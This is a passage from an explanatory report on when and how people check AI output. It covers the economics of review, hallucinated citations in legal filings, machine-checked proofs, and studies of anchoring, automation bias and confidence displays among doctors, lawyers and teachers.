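If 2% of memos contain an error, a check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × 5,000 = 60 dollars, which is more than it costs. If only 1% contain an error, it prevents a loss of 30 dollars and no longer pays. In general, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the catch rate, *L* the loss from an error and *k* the cost of a check, checking pays if:

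(1 − *a*) × *c* × *L* > *k*

Here the break-even error rate is 50 / (0.6 × 5,000), or about 1.7%. This assumes that the lawyer never introduces an error into a correct memo. If she did so in just 0.5% of the correct memos, at the same cost per error, checking would not pay even at a 2% error rate, because the new errors would add an average loss of 24.50 dollars per memo.

As an AI improves, people have less reason to check its output, even though it still makes some errors. For example, if an AI gets 2% of a firm's 1,000 memos wrong and checkers miss 8 of those 20, clients receive 8 wrong memos. If a better AI halves the error rate but the firm stops checking, clients receive 10.

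The firm's decision to stop checking would be sensible if one party paid for everything. For 1,000 memos, switching from the old AI with checks to the new AI without them cuts the total cost from 90,000 dollars, including 50,000 for checking, to 50,000. But the firm usually pays for the checking unless it can bill for the time, while clients bear much of the loss from errors. If clients bear all of it, their losses rise from 40,000 to 50,000 dollars while the firm saves 50,000.

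A firm that bears only a tenth of each loss has even less incentive to check. At a 2% error rate, a check saves it 6 dollars, and checking would pay for itself only if more than one memo in six were wrong. Fines and liability for negligence can restore the incentive by shifting more of the loss to the people who can check.

Faster checks have a similar effect. If better links to sources cut the check to five minutes without lowering the catch rate, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.4%. Relying on the average loss can also be misleading when much more is at stake. If 50,000 dollars depends on a memo, a 20-minute check prevents an expected loss of 300 dollars at a 1% error rate, and is well worth doing.

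### Legal research, where checks are available but often skipped

Lawyers can check most of what a legal research tool produces by opening the sources it cites, and recent tests suggest that they need to. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked commercial tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether US states had particular provisions on unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" to every question.

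The two tools made different kinds of error. Westlaw's tool often reported provisions that did not exist, sometimes pointing to unrelated sections of the law, and a lawyer could discover this by opening those sections. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions that did exist, and a lawyer would have to repeat the research to find the rest.

The answer key came from a survey that takes government lawyers over six months to compile, but it was still incomplete. A tool that some of the researchers had helped build correctly identified provisions the lawyers had missed. When the researchers corrected the key and rescored that tool, its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They did not rescore the commercial tools, so those scores are less certain than they appear. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut background information from their questions.

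Results on general legal research are better. In 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested four AI products on 200 questions typical of private practice. The products were accurate on 79% to 81% of them, compared with 71% for lawyers working without AI. In an older test, reported in *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025), Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's research assistant 42%. Legal tools in that test made false or unsupported statements on 17% to 33% of queries. The two tests used different questions, so comparing the results doesn't show how much the tools have improved.

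The number of claims in an answer also affects how much work it takes to check. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems that search legal texts and write answers from what they find. On questions about EU data protection law, one of the systems with the fewest flawed answers made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but one answer in five contained at least one unsupported claim. A lawyer looking for unsupported claims would have to check all 18 or so in each answer, and in four answers out of five she would find none.

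The best-known failures involve a much quicker check. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up a case takes less than a minute, so effort alone hardly explains why the lawyers didn't do it. They may have seen no benefit in checking because it did not occur to them that the cases could be fake. LexBlog describes the human reviewer as the safeguard that failed.

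Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 690 cases in mid-December 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Hallucinations still reach high-value litigation. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a $21 million dispute between two oil companies in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up.

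New cases may be declining. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He does not think there are many cases, all things considered. But his database mainly covers filings where a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also notes that only the people who got caught are visible.

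Subtler errors may also be going unnoticed. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) counted 933 matters, of the 2,203 then in the database, in which someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. A lookup tool will pass these citations because the authorities exist. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries and interpretations harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

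Courts have responded by making the consequences of errors more serious for lawyers. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to 10,000 dollars of the other side's costs. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Courts also lose time to these errors because they have to check the citations and hold hearings on sanctions.

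Penalties and training do not guarantee a real check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his filing contained invented quotations. His correction removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had rules on AI use and had trained over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself.

Another AI can do some of the checking cheaply. Demir gave models passages from court opinions that cited a case, and asked which of several legal holdings the case was cited for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had removed the right holding. On those questions, six inexpensive language models chose a wrong holding between 38% and 86% of the time instead of answering "none of these". Demir then paired the best of them with a model that gives a probability for each option, and accepted an answer only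 when both agreed. This halved the wrong citations, but it also sent some questions with a right answer to a person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary lookup, and Demir knows of no empirical estimate of that.

The problem extends beyond law. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

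### Mathematics, where a machine does the checking

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take a person about 24 years of working days. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

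A proof written in Lean can be checked without anyone following the argument. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that its definitions mean what mathematicians take them to mean, and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. They also have to trust the kernel, so it helps to run the proof through separately written checkers. The statement takes only a few lines, and checking it takes no more work when the proof is long or strange.

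This arrangement avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and effort, because human checking takes about the same effort even when the AI works on harder problems. But it requires an exact statement of what counts as right, which few professional tasks have. An engineer could ask an AI to prove that payroll code matches a written specification. If the specification starts overtime at the wrong hour, the proof will be valid but employees will still get the wrong pay. A hospital would find it even harder to write down exactly what makes a treatment right for a patient.

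### Reviewing work outside one's own field

How hard an output is to check also depends on who checks it. Suppose an AI drafts a report for the patient with the head scan, identifying a bleed and recommending that she stop her blood-thinning drug. The radiologist can verify the bleed, but another specialist has to judge whether her risk of stroke makes stopping the drug dangerous. Both the finding and the recommendation appear in the same report, in language the radiologist understands.

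Yang and Ma (2026) call this problem "Professional Domain Drift" in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*. They divide a professional's knowledge into strong, mixed and weak domains, and expect the greatest danger in the mixed ones. People know they are laymen in a weak domain, but in a mixed one they recognise the terms and may overestimate their ability to judge the reasoning.

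The idea is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Yang and Ma cite a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants did worse with AI on one task. The researchers chose that task because it was beyond the AI's abilities, not because it was outside the consultants' expertise. Yang and Ma's own pilot tested whether a language model could adapt its warnings to a description of the user. For a user with computing expertise, the model gave warnings on 1 of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. When the user was instead described as a literature professor, it gave warnings on all 30 computing questions. The pilot did not measure whether such warnings improve decisions.

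Someone outside a field can sometimes verify an answer she could never have found, just as she might check a route through a maze. Fok and Weld point out that she still needs to know enough to recognise a correct solution. A radiologist could confirm that a cardiology guideline contains the sentence the AI quotes, but probably not that the guideline fits a particular patient.

An organisation can include this in its cost estimate. In the law firm example, suppose the memo concerns tax and the lawyer who checks it works in employment law. If her catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, the break-even error rate rises from 1.7% to 5%. A tax specialist who charges 450 dollars an hour and takes 10 minutes costs 75 dollars per check. If the specialist catches 60% of errors, the check breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%. At an error rate of 3%, only the specialist's check would pay for itself.

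## What reviewers miss, and why

Professionals sometimes examine a case thoroughly, reach the right answer, and then abandon it because an AI disagrees. They do this because of how people weigh the AI's answer against their own, and because of the conditions they work in. The effort of checking can't explain it, since they have already done the work.

### Physicians working with an AI that gradually failed

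In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants saw a visual display of each sound and an AI recommendation, and could replay the sound as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken.

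Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half, the judgment-first group, gave their own classification, then saw the AI's and could revise their answer. Across both groups, joint accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, joint accuracy was lower than the AI's own accuracy. In the other three it was higher than the AI's, so participants caught some errors. But in those three blocks it was lower than the judgment-first group's accuracy before seeing the advice, so by that standard the AI was doing harm as soon as its accuracy dropped to 60%.

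Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so joint accuracy there equals the catch rate. A participant could have scored 50% by guessing and 100% by always choosing the opposite of what the AI recommended. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation first scored 64.6%, while those who recorded their own answer before seeing it scored 52.1%, hardly better than guessing. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that judging first would help.

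Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, 12.5% of them (six people) mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

A gradual decline is hard to see from individual cases. Suppose a reviewer is right on 80% of recordings and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is 90% accurate, they disagree on (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 26% of recordings. When its accuracy drops to 60%, they disagree on 44%. Over ten recordings, disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, which she could easily attribute to a run of difficult cases. When the AI is always wrong, they disagree on eight in ten. She would probably notice that, but she would still have to decide whether she or the AI had got worse, and the procedure had no step for telling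 participants the right answers.

The trial has several limits. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were more experienced doctors, although experience made no difference to the results. They worked in a laboratory on one narrow task, without a patient to examine. Real systems seldom fail so quickly or completely, and the blocks always came in the same order, which could have affected the results. The last block also combined wrong advice with mismatched displays, so the researchers cannot say for certain which caused the low scores. However, the judgment-first group saw the same mismatched displays when they made their unaided classifications, and those showed no significant decline, which suggests that the advice was the main cause.

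### Doubting one's own judgment

The judgment-first participants became less confident in their unaided answers as the AI failed, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to wrongly doubt themselves instead of the AI.

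That would have been reasonable if the figure had been true. Suppose a doctor who is right on 80% of recordings disagrees with an AI that she believes is right on 96%. If there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right. The chance that she is right and the AI is wrong is 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032, and the chance of the reverse is 0.20 × 0.96 = 0.192. She is therefore right in 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.192), or about 14%, of their disagreements, so she should usually defer to the AI.

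If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60%, the chance that only she is right becomes 0.32 and the chance that only the AI is right becomes 0.12, so she is right in 73% of disagreements. If she keeps deferring to the AI, she will get most of those cases wrong. A conscientious reviewer can therefore do harm by trusting an outdated accuracy figure. A hospital that quotes the vendor's validation result to its radiologists should check that the result still holds for its own scanners and patients.

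### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. Researchers record the person's initial estimate, the advice and the final estimate, and calculate how far the person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A pathologist might estimate that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, see an AI estimate of 40%, and settle on 30%. She has moved half the distance to the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave it is 0.5.

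In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeat the task two weeks later with AI estimates on screen. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. On a variant of the measure above, the average weight on the AI's estimate was 0.51, so the experts gave it about as much weight as their own.

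Moving halfway is sensible if the two estimates are independent and equally good. People usually move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, so the experts were comparatively receptive. But they also moved towards the AI's estimate, though less far, when it was worse than their own.

A small change in a pathologist's estimate can change a patient's treatment when the decision depends on a threshold. One form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so a pathologist who raises an estimate from 20% to 30% crosses that threshold. If the true figure is below 25%, the test may miss a mutation, and doctors may choose the wrong therapy.

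Of the experts' 560 estimates with AI, 67 crossed the threshold in the direction of the AI's estimate. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38, or 7% of all estimates, made a right assessment wrong. The AI therefore introduced more errors at the threshold than it corrected, even though it reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. An organisation that looked only at the average error would have considered the tool a success.

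The 7% figure is less certain than the evidence of anchoring. No group repeated the task without AI, and pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal anyway, so some of the 38 changes might have happened without the advice.

People also anchor on answers from other people. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The mark was always wrong. The exercise deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could easily work out from a list showing which of the five answers were correct.

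When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the average error was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

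The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea that teachers defer more to an AI than to a colleague. Teachers corrected overly generous marks about as well whether they were attributed to an AI or a colleague. When the suggested marks were too harsh, most of the error that remained after teachers' corrections also appeared under both labels. Some of that error may not be due to anchoring, because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion for comparison.

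Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the difference in the harsh version to how able the teachers thought the grader was. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that teachers, on average, rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

### Working under time pressure

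A reviewer can accept an AI's answer almost instantly but may need minutes to form her own, so when she is in a hurry she has a reason to rely on the AI's answer even if she doubts it. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. With the countdown, the average weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

Time pressure did not make experts abandon right answers more often. They did so in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. But the wrong answers they switched to were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. With so few cases, the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

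Earlier studies conflict, and in some of them people relied less on automation when time was short, possibly because advice takes time to read and consider. A hurried expert may ignore it if she can judge the case at a glance. A countdown on each image also differs from the usual time pressure in a hospital, where a pathologist has a queue of samples and can decide which ones to rush. An organisation would learn more from comparing its own quiet and busy shifts than from applying the results of either kind of experiment.

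### Losing vigilance and missing rare errors

People become less vigilant during long monitoring, as Bainbridge described. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads make the decline worse. Fading vigilance probably does not explain the heart-sound results, because the participants' unaided answers did not get worse by the end of the session.

Rare errors are easy to miss, even for a fully alert reviewer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe later found a similar effect in breast screening. Radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half the cases had cancer, but 30% when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work,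 where cancer is rare.

This effect occurs because people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Reviewers of AI output are looking for errors, which become rarer as the AI improves, so both changes in behaviour should become more pronounced. This prediction is an inference, since the volunteers and radiologists were searching images unaided.

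When AI errors are rare, wanting stronger evidence before overriding is partly rational. Suppose a radiologist notices an oddity in an AI reading that is ten times as common in wrong readings as in right ones. If half of all readings are wrong, the odds that this one is wrong are 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. If only 2% are wrong, the odds are 10 × (2 / 98), or about 0.2 to 1, which is a 17% chance. In the second case, she should accept the reading unless missing an error is much worse than overriding a correct reading.

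If all errors count equally, an override is justified only when the oddity is more than 49 times as common among wrong readings as among correct ones. The catch rate must likewise reach 49 times the false rejection rate when an AI is 98% accurate. Her catch rate can therefore fall as the AI improves, even if her skill and effort stay the same. If a hospital wants her to catch rare bleeds, it must tell her that it considers a missed bleed much worse than a false alarm. Otherwise, she may sensibly let doubtful readings pass.

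Rare errors are especially hard to catch when they are omissions, because no flag directs the reviewer to them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

### Taking fluent wording as a sign of accuracy

People who write about something they do not understand often hesitate, contradict themselves or misuse technical terms. Polished writing is therefore weak but real evidence that a human author knows the subject. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so a reviewer who relies on polish will trust wrong outputs as much as right ones. Psychologists have also found that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read.

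The best evidence suggests that convincing explanations for wrong AI advice mislead laypeople more than physicians. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people made diagnoses with the help of explanations from a language model. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.

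This does not isolate the effect of the wording, because a wrong explanation also offers reasons, and the laypeople may have found those persuasive however they were phrased. A direct test would present the same wrong answer and reasons in polished and clumsy versions. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the danger of fluent wording for clinicians as an untested concern. A law firm could run such a test by having lawyers review memos that contain the same mistake in good and bad prose.

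### Signs of each limit in review records

An organisation can check its own records for signs of each of these limits, but some signs are visible only if it records the reviewer's first answer or later finds out which outputs were wrong.

| Limit | What the records might show |
|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Reviewers lose confidence while their unaided accuracy holds up |
| Anchoring | Final estimates lie closer to the AI's than first estimates did, even when the AI is far off |
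| Time pressure | Overrides become rarer as the queue grows, although the cases are similar |
| Declining vigilance | Reviewers catch fewer errors late in a session |
| Rare errors | Reviewers catch fewer errors in daily work than in a test where errors are common |
| Fluent wording | Reviewers catch a mistake in a clumsy draft but miss it in a polished one |

A simple override count is enough to detect some of these signs. Suppose the head-scan tool is wrong on 4% of scans at all times of day, and radiologists override it on 5% of scans during quiet shifts but only 1% during busy ones. Even if every override on the busy shifts is correct, the radiologists are catching at most 25% of the errors (1% / 4%). The catch rate cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. We can conclude much less from the 5% on quiet shifts, because all of those overrides could be mistakes.

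### What expertise and training protect against

The best-known evidence on expertise is a 2023 mammography experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists it among the main studies of harm from AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, using suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

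When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right on 20% of mammograms, the moderately experienced on 25%, and even the very experienced on only 46%. The radiologists gave no unaided ratings, so the experiment cannot show how many of the mammograms they would have got wrong without the suggestion.

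Later studies found mixed effects of experience. Among the pathologists Rosbach and colleagues tested, the weight given to the AI's estimate fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. The total difference between the lowest and highest groups was about 0.18, although only two participants were in the lowest. In the Columbia study, resistance to bad advice also increased with time in clinical practice. But experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial, and years of teaching did not affect how the Greek teachers responded to the AI label.

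These results may be compatible because experienced professionals have more right answers to begin with and better reasons for keeping them. But they can't tell from experience whether the AI has changed since last month. Experience also has a drawback because, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, someone who gives less weight to advice will ignore some of the good advice too.

Familiarity with technology does not seem to protect reviewers from being influenced by an AI label. In the harsh version of the marking experiment, the label had a clear effect on teachers who rated themselves highly on technology, on those with postgraduate degrees and on those under 51. It had no detectable effect on the other teachers in each comparison. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups differ, but managers should not assume that enthusiastic users of AI will be its best reviewers.

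The main evidence on training comes from a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

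Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). That average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

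NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a study in which physicians could choose whether to consult an AI, and about 70% of participants in each group did. Letting professionals choose whether to use a tool is therefore not enough to protect them from its errors.

The trial shows that flawed AI advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a substantial course. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

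Warnings about bias may have limited effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results. A doctor who does not know that a drug can cause her patient's symptoms will not notice that the AI failed to mention it, even if she is more suspicious of the AI's output.

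### Why some studies find so little harm

A trial in lung pathology provides the strongest evidence that these dangers can be small in practice. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists improved. Pathologists who had been right unaided adopted a wrong answer from the AI in only 12 of the 5,264 pairs of diagnoses (0.2%).

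The pathologists caught few of the AI's errors, though. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 pairs (2.3%). In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26, or 22%, a lower share than in the last block of the heart-sound trial.

In 81 of those 93 wrong diagnoses, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the AI did not cause most of the errors. On the cases where the AI failed, the pathologists were right unaided only 28% of the time (34 of 120), compared with 83% overall, so the AI mostly failed on cases that were also hard for people. With the AI, the pathologists changed 12 of those 34 right answers (35%) to wrong ones.

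The share of all decisions that the AI's errors spoil is the product of three numbers: how often the AI is wrong, how often the reviewer would have been right in those cases, and how often she then gives up her right answer. Here that is:

0.023 × 0.28 × 0.35 = 0.002, or 0.2%

If the same pathologists gave up right answers just as readily, but worked with an AI that was wrong on 30% of cases and whose errors were unrelated to theirs, they would abandon a right answer for a wrong one in about 9% of cases (0.30 × 0.83 × 0.35). Rosbach and colleagues found 7% with an AI that was highly accurate on only about half of the images. The experts in the two studies may therefore have responded to wrong advice in much the same way, even though one result looks alarming and the other reassuring.

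The studies also differ in where the errors came from:

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | Source of the errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block | 100% | Researchers | Participants caught 58% |
| Mammography | 30% of the main set | Researchers | Radiologists rated 20% to 46% of these correctly, depending on experience |
| AI-trained physicians | Half of the cases, in one group | Researchers | Scores were 14 points lower across all cases |
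| Tumour cell estimates | Substantially wrong on about half of images | A real AI | 7% of all estimates went from right to wrong |
| Lung pathology | 2.3% | A real AI | Pathologists caught 22%, and 0.2% of all diagnoses went from right to wrong |

When researchers plant errors in AI output, they can place them in cases that experts would normally get right. Reviewers are more likely to catch these errors, but the errors can also mislead people who would have answered correctly on their own. A real AI tends to fail on hard cases, where experts are more likely to be wrong even without its advice and less likely to notice its errors. Studies that use planted errors can therefore overstate both how much harm AI advice does and how well review protects against it.

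The lung trial also shows that ignoring good advice may be a bigger problem than overreliance. The AI alone was right in 97.7% of pairs, six points more than the pathologists who used it. They made a wrong diagnosis in 438 pairs, and the AI had been right in 344 of these, so ignoring good advice was involved in more than three times as many errors as accepting or failing to correct bad advice. Warning these pathologists to be more sceptical could easily have made their decisions worse. The trial took place at one hospital, and the balance would be different with a weaker AI.

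Doctors with a patient in front of them may also resist advice better than participants who see only a written case or an image. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which researchers checked the consultation notes for signs that doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the two groups' notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison did not measure how often they caught its mistakes.

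An organisation can estimate its own risk from the same three numbers. Suppose the head-scan tool is wrong on 10% of scans, and radiologists reading unaided would get 60% of those right. If they give up 35% of those right answers, as the lung pathologists did, the tool will turn 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.35 = 2.1% of all readings from right to wrong, or 21 in every 1,000 scans. The hospital would then have to compare those with the readings that the tool corrects.

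## Choosing what to show alongside the output

An AI system can show reviewers its answer alone or add something to help them judge it, such as a confidence figure, an explanation or a source. Most additions change how often people accept the answer. A useful addition leads them to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, but few have done so in trials.

### The bare answer

An answer shown on its own takes seconds to read and leaves the reviewer's attention free for the case, but it gives her no supporting information to check. In a tutoring task reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and lay participants were wrong on 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on those questions.

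A single recommendation can sometimes help specialists more than its quality would suggest. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give each patient. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. Each physician decided one case without AI and the others with one of three kinds of AI advice.

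| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation did best, although the researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice. It significantly outperformed only the format that showed options to avoid, and no format differed significantly from working unaided.

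Physicians who saw one recommendation often adjusted it. When it was poor, 39% of their choices were one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid, compared with 26% of unaided choices. When it was good, they chose a neighbouring treatment less often than unaided physicians did. They also chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided physicians did, with no clear sign that they did so less when it was poor, so the format did not remove overreliance. A few wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. This kind of adjustment is possible only when an answer can be partly right, which is not the case when a radiologist is deciding whether a scan shows a bleed.

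An organisation could also hide the AI's answer from the reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure where a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Deciding separately gave more accurate results across ten datasets. People rarely changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them, but the second person usually sided with the AI when it was right. The procedure requires a second professional's time for every disagreement.

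### A confidence figure

A confidence figure is meant to help the reviewer decide which cases to check most closely. It can do that only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers marked 90% are right, and if it varies enough between cases. Suppose the head-scan tool is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and gives a calibrated 97% on 800 of them and 62% on the other 200. The 800 scans then contain 24 errors and the 200 contain 76, so a radiologist who concentrates on the 200 can cover about three quarters of the errors by closely checking a fifth of the scans.

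On hard questions, a language model's stated confidence only partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 questions that models and people both often get wrong, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random from a model's answers, Claude Sonnet had stated higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rescaling the stated confidence levels improved their overall calibration but did not necessarily make errors easier to pick out.

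People respond to an AI's stated certainty even when it carries no information about whether the AI is right. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 online participants eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents that they could open. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. By design, half the verdicts were wrong, and high certainty was no more common among the right ones. Participants still used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty.

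Even an informative confidence score may not improve decisions if the reviewer struggles with the same cases as the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people sensibly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often, but made no better decisions because they also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. It also reports that hedged wording lowered acceptance without raising accuracy. In a very small test in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores while classifying blood cells, and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

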